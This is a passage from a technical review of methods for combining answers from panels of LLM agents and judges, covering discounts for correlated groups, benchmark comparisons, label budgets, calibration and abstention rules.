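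Nearly all the improvement came from the weights. A single vote weighted by base model scored 71.7% and did as well as the full method, which estimates accuracy repeatedly. Splitting one vote among a group's members scored 71.6%, compared with 67.2% for giving the whole vote to the group's most common answer, with the same groups.

### Weak groups and strong groups

To see how much the results depended on this particular pool, Berti-Equille tested 713 smaller pools on each benchmark. Some were random selections of 5 to 11 agents. Others contained all four Qwen agents and at most three Llama agents, so the strongest group was also the largest. The table compares discounting by base model with majority vote.

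| Largest group in the pool | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Not the most accurate | Helped in 98% of pools | Helped in 87% |
| Most accurate, in a random pool | Hurt in 84% | Hurt in 77% |
| Most accurate, by design | Hurt in 87% | Hurt in 94% |

On MMLU, the median change was +10 percentage points in the first row and −3 and −5 points in the others. The discount hurt in most pools of each kind on TruthfulQA and made almost no difference on SciQ.

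Two stress tests confirmed the pattern. In one, Berti-Equille added up to ten slightly altered copies of the strongest Qwen agent to the full pool. Majority vote's accuracy on MMLU rose from 61.2% to 80.8% because the copies were usually right, while the discount by base model stayed between 71% and 72%. In the other, the ARC test, the added agents all gave the same wrong answer, and majority vote collapsed once they outnumbered the rest. The discount by base model stayed at about 86% when the agents' records showed that they shared a model. When the records hid this, the agreement discount reached 72%.

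Berti-Equille tested whether two statistics, chosen in advance, could predict without labels whether the discount would help or hurt a pool. The first was how often the largest group's most common answer matched the other agents' most common answer. The second was how often the discount changed the majority's answer. Across all 2,852 pools, the first statistic ranked a pool that the discount helped above one that it hurt only 53% of the time, and the second did so only 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

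In an ideal case, agreement rates contain the missing information. If the aggregator counts the six copies in the opening example as one voice, that voice agrees with each independent voice on 58% of questions, and the independent voices agree with each other on 52%. Ai and colleagues' equations for learning accuracy from pairs then correctly give the copies an accuracy of 90%. But this requires distinguishing 52% from the 50% that guessing would produce, and with 1,000 questions the standard error of each pair's agreement rate is about 1.6 points. Real groups also share errors with one another, which distorts the rates further.

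### The value of twenty labelled questions

A few labelled questions can show whether the discount helps or hurts, even when thousands of unlabelled ones can't. When Berti-Equille picked the agent with the best record on 20 labelled questions, that agent was more accurate than every aggregation method tested on MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA. On MMLU it scored 80.5%, compared with 71.1% for the discount by base model. Five labelled questions were enough to pick an agent that beat the discount on MMLU.

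So few labels were enough because the agents differed so much in accuracy. Any of the four Qwen agents would have beaten the discounted vote on MMLU, and 20 questions are easily enough to tell an agent at 80% from one at 47%. The result would not apply to nine independent agents that were each 70% accurate. Choosing one of them would give 70% however many labels the aggregator had, while a majority vote would give 90%.

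Labels helped much less when Berti-Equille used them to set the threshold for grouping agents. With a threshold tuned on ten labels, accuracy on MMLU was 66.9%, compared with 71.3% when an automatic rule set the threshold without labels. Tuning needed about 40 labels to beat the automatic rule. Giving the method the correct answers to up to 20% of the questions and letting it infer the rest changed its accuracy by at most two points.

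An aggregator can reduce the number of labels it needs by choosing which questions to label. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) describes a method that starts with the questions on which models disagree most. Across 23 datasets, the method found the best model with 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. For questions that arrive one at a time, *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) reports a reduction of up to 72%. However, a sample that favours disagreement gives a misleading estimate of a model's accuracy on ordinary questions. It also contains few unanimous answers, whose error rate matters most to an aggregator, so measuring that rate requires a separate random sample.

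Using known answers to weight several models can work better than using them to pick the best one. Komiyama and colleagues learned weights from a small number of known answers for mixtures such as three models on GPQA Diamond and seven on MATH500. These mixtures could beat the best individual model, even when that model's answer was a vote over unlimited samples. The aggregator should therefore compare a weighted panel with its best member on questions it did not use to set the weights or pick that member.

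### Why published results differ

Berti-Equille's nine-point gain seems to conflict with *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where Kohli found that better ways of combining votes recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

| Rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
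| Weights from each judge's accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights from error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

The second and third rules closed at most 11% of the gap between majority vote and a simulated independent panel. The last rule closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI, so Kohli considers it unstable. Both kinds of weights came from labelled questions.

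The two results are compatible because the panels were different. Berti-Equille's panel had six versions of one weak model, and the discount corrected their excess votes. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families, had similar accuracies on MNLI (64% to 72%) and were nearly as correlated across companies as within them. No weak group dominated the vote, so there was little for a discount to correct. Dawid–Skene and accuracy weights do not discount groups anyway.

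The studies also measured success differently. If Berti-Equille's 13 agents erred independently, a vote among them would be right on roughly 97% of the MMLU questions. By Kohli's measure, the rise from 62.4% to 71.6% therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap to that figure. A discount can undo the harm from duplicated votes, but it can't recover a correct answer that too few agents gave.

Four more elaborate methods beat majority vote in tests reported by their developers, but three of them fell below it in Berti-Equille's comparison. In the table, the two columns of original results come from the developers' tests, and the last column comes from Berti-Equille's MMLU test, where majority vote scored 62.4%.

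| Method | Original test | Majority vote | Method | Berti-Equille's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising model | Relevance of passages | 80% | 90% | 62.0% |
| CARE, version for scores | Toxic comments | 69.1% | 77.8% | 58.0% |
| Inverse surprising popularity | MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 63.9% |
| Weights from inverse surprising popularity | MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 58.7% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested their Ising model with six judges on two other tasks. It scored 79% on toxicity and 68% on summaries, compared with 69% and 60% for majority vote. The model learned from between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items per task. Their main comparison shows an improvement over other voting methods, but it leaves out the best single judge, so it doesn't show whether the Ising model is better than using one judge.

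Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small judges. On the six datasets with numerical scores, the version of CARE for scores always had the lowest error. The largest reduction in error they report is 26.8% compared with a majority vote over scores, but on the same dataset it is 9% compared with a plain average, which is the more natural rule for scores. On the other six datasets, which involved classification or preferences, the version for binary judgments beat majority vote every time, while the version for scores did worse than majority vote on three.

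Ai and colleagues' methods beat majority vote in at least 96% of their tests of panels with one model from each of four families. The best single model still scored higher on MMLU, at 91.0%, but their best method slightly beat it on the other two datasets. They also tested all eight models together, but that panel had two models from each family, so no family could dominate as the Llama agents did.

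Part of the difference comes from the implementations. Berti-Equille had to approximate the Ising model, because the original handles only yes-or-no labels. For CARE, Berti-Equille turned each option of each question into a separate yes-or-no item. The published code also failed on most of the data, because agents with identical answers produced a correlation matrix that it could not invert. Berti-Equille fixed this by adding a small constant to the matrix. Even on simulated independent agents, this version scored 95.9%, below the 97.8% for majority vote, so its low MMLU score is weak evidence of how CARE performs on the scores it was designed for.

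The rest of the difference probably comes from the pool. Ai and colleagues' main results assume conditional independence, which six agents on one model clearly violate. CARE assumes that quality causes the strongest shared variation, but a large family of weak models can cause stronger variation. Berti-Equille also had far fewer questions for estimating dependence on the smaller benchmarks than Balasubramanian and colleagues did.

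### Adding copies on purpose

An aggregator should test a discount on its own panel and the kind of question it handles. It can use one set of labelled questions to choose groups, thresholds and weights, and keep another set for one final comparison of the discounted result with majority vote and the best single panel member.

Only questions on which two rules give different answers can show which rule is more accurate. Suppose a discount changes 30 of 200 answers, correcting 20 and spoiling 10. Accuracy rises by five points, but a discount with no real effect on accuracy would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. Establishing whether the gain is real requires more questions.

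The test can then add copies of an accurate panel member in one run and copies of a member that gives chosen wrong answers in another, as Berti-Equille did. The copies should differ slightly from the original and carry no record of their origin, because exact or declared copies are easy to find. A successful discount keeps accuracy almost constant in both runs. If accuracy rises sharply with copies of the accurate member, the discount is still counting the extra votes, and it would probably count copies of an inaccurate member too. If the accurate member is much better than the discounted panel, it should get more weight based on its answers to labelled questions, not because it has copies.

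A test of the discount needs faults that strike a whole group of judges at once. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) instead corrupted individual judges' scores, at rates of up to 50%. It compared the average of three judges' scores with their geometric median, the point whose total distance from the scores is smallest. When 30% of the scores had each attribute set at random to the top or bottom of the scale, the median's typical error was 1.18 and the average's was about 1.45. With no corruption, the median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's.

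They corrupted each judge separately. If each of three judges fails on 30% of items, two or more fail on the same item 22% of the time, and the median is unreliable on those items. If all three share a fault that affects 30% of items, the median has no sound score to draw on for any of those items. An aggregator that tests its rule only on separate faults will overestimate how well the rule handles shared ones.

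Another test should add hostile agents that imitate an honest one. Suppose A, B and C say yes, D and E say no, and all five are independent. Yes wins by three votes to two. Now a hostile party adds nine agents that copied A's answers on every earlier question but say no on this one. An agreement discount treats A and its imitators as one group and gives each of the ten agents a weight of 1/10. No then wins by 2.9 votes to 2.1.

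Without a discount, the vote would have been even more lopsided, at 11 to three. But the discount lets the imitators take over A's vote, and A is an attractive target if it has a good record. A can lose influence even if no one is hostile, because honest newcomers may copy A for its accuracy and then misjudge one question. The aggregator can fix this by finding out who copied whom. If timestamps or records show that A answered first, it can restore A's full vote and discount only the imitators.

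### Checking confidence as well as accuracy

Comparing accuracy can miss a discount's main benefit. When all the voices are equally correlated, the discount changes the aggregator's confidence but none of its answers. The aggregator should therefore check calibration, for example whether answers given a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time.

Kohli's unanimous MNLI answers were right 90.9% of the time, rather than the 99.98% expected from independent judges. One way to score a stated probability is to take the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer and reverse its sign, so that lower scores are better. An aggregator that gave 99.98% to every unanimous answer would average about 0.78, and one that gave 90.9% would average 0.30, although both would choose the same answers.

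The best-calibrated panel can also differ from the most accurate one. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared votes by different models with repeated votes by one model. When individual accuracy was equal, the repeated votes could be better calibrated but less accurate as a group. On olympiad mathematics problems, with the same 12 candidate solutions to choose from, selecting by agreement among four models gave a right answer to 72.6% of problems, compared with 65.4% for selecting the most common answer among the 12.

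### Abstaining and seeking new evidence

A calibrated probability lets the aggregator use a rule for when to answer. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the aggregator should answer only when the probability of being right is above 90%. Below that, it can abstain, pass the question to a person or look for more evidence.

Abstaining whenever the voices disagree is not enough, because it keeps every mistake that they all share. Liu gives a formula for how common these are. Let a be the models' average accuracy, ρ their error correlation and s the probability that a model that errs picks the most tempting wrong answer. If accuracy varies smoothly from question to question, M models all give that wrong answer on a share of questions equal to

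s^M × Π [(1 − a)v + j] / (v + j), for j from 0 to M − 1, where v = 1/ρ − 1

Four models with a = 0.7, ρ = 0.4 and s = 0.75 would all err on 9.3% of questions and agree on the tempting wrong answer on 3.0%. With the same accuracy and no correlation, they would agree on that answer on only 0.3%. The correlated models would all be right on 45% of questions, so about 6% of their unanimous answers would be wrong. In Liu's tests, four models agreed on a wrong answer on 0.4% of questions in MATH-500, 3.0% in GPQA and 14.3% in MMLU-Pro.

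In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) looked for ways to catch such errors in a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers from one model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers initially agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. The system then searched for documents that supported other answers, and the model answered eight more times with those documents in view. Across the paper's tests, wrong unanimous answers changed 14% to 26.5% of the time, and right ones changed 3.3% to 5.5% of the time.

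Suppose the rates are 20% and 4%. On the MedQA questions, a change of answer would then raise the probability that the original was wrong from 13% to 44%, while an unchanged answer would still be wrong 11% of the time. The challenge therefore helps identify suspicious answers, but the lack of a change is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

Wang and colleagues combined this test with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another. They used labelled questions to choose how high the combined score must be before the system answers. For each possible threshold, they counted the mistakes among the labelled questions the system would answer. They accepted the threshold only if so few mistakes would be unlikely if the true error rate were above the chosen limit. With a limit of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of them wrong. Answering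 all the unanimous questions would have given an error rate of 13.4%, also below the limit, but they would have needed more labelled questions to establish that.

The same calculation shows how many labels an aggregator needs. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, it needs 29 answered questions with no mistakes, 46 with one mistake, or 61 with two. If it tries five thresholds, each has to pass at 99% confidence, so it needs 44 answered questions with no mistakes instead of 29. Twenty labels may be enough to choose a good agent, but they cannot establish an error rate this low. The guarantee also holds only if later questions resemble the labelled ones, so it lapses when a model changes or a new group joins the panel.

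If the aggregator can get further evidence for only some questions, close votes are the obvious place to use it. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average measures such as the effective number of voices can miss a signal whose value lies in the few cases where one more vote decides the result. Among nine independent voices with 70% accuracy, a five-to-four majority has odds of 7 to 3 of being right. An independent check that is right 80% of the time and contradicts the majority divides those odds by four, which reverses the answer. Against an eight-to-one majority, the same check would leave the answer unchanged.

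When the voices share a source, an aggregator should check a random sample of unanimous answers as well as the disagreements. In Kohli's MNLI test, the majority made 280 mistakes, 251 on questions where the judges disagreed and 29 where they were unanimous. An aggregator that checked only the disagreements would miss all 29. The check has to draw on something outside the group, such as a document that no voice has read, a calculation by a program, or a person who knows the subject.
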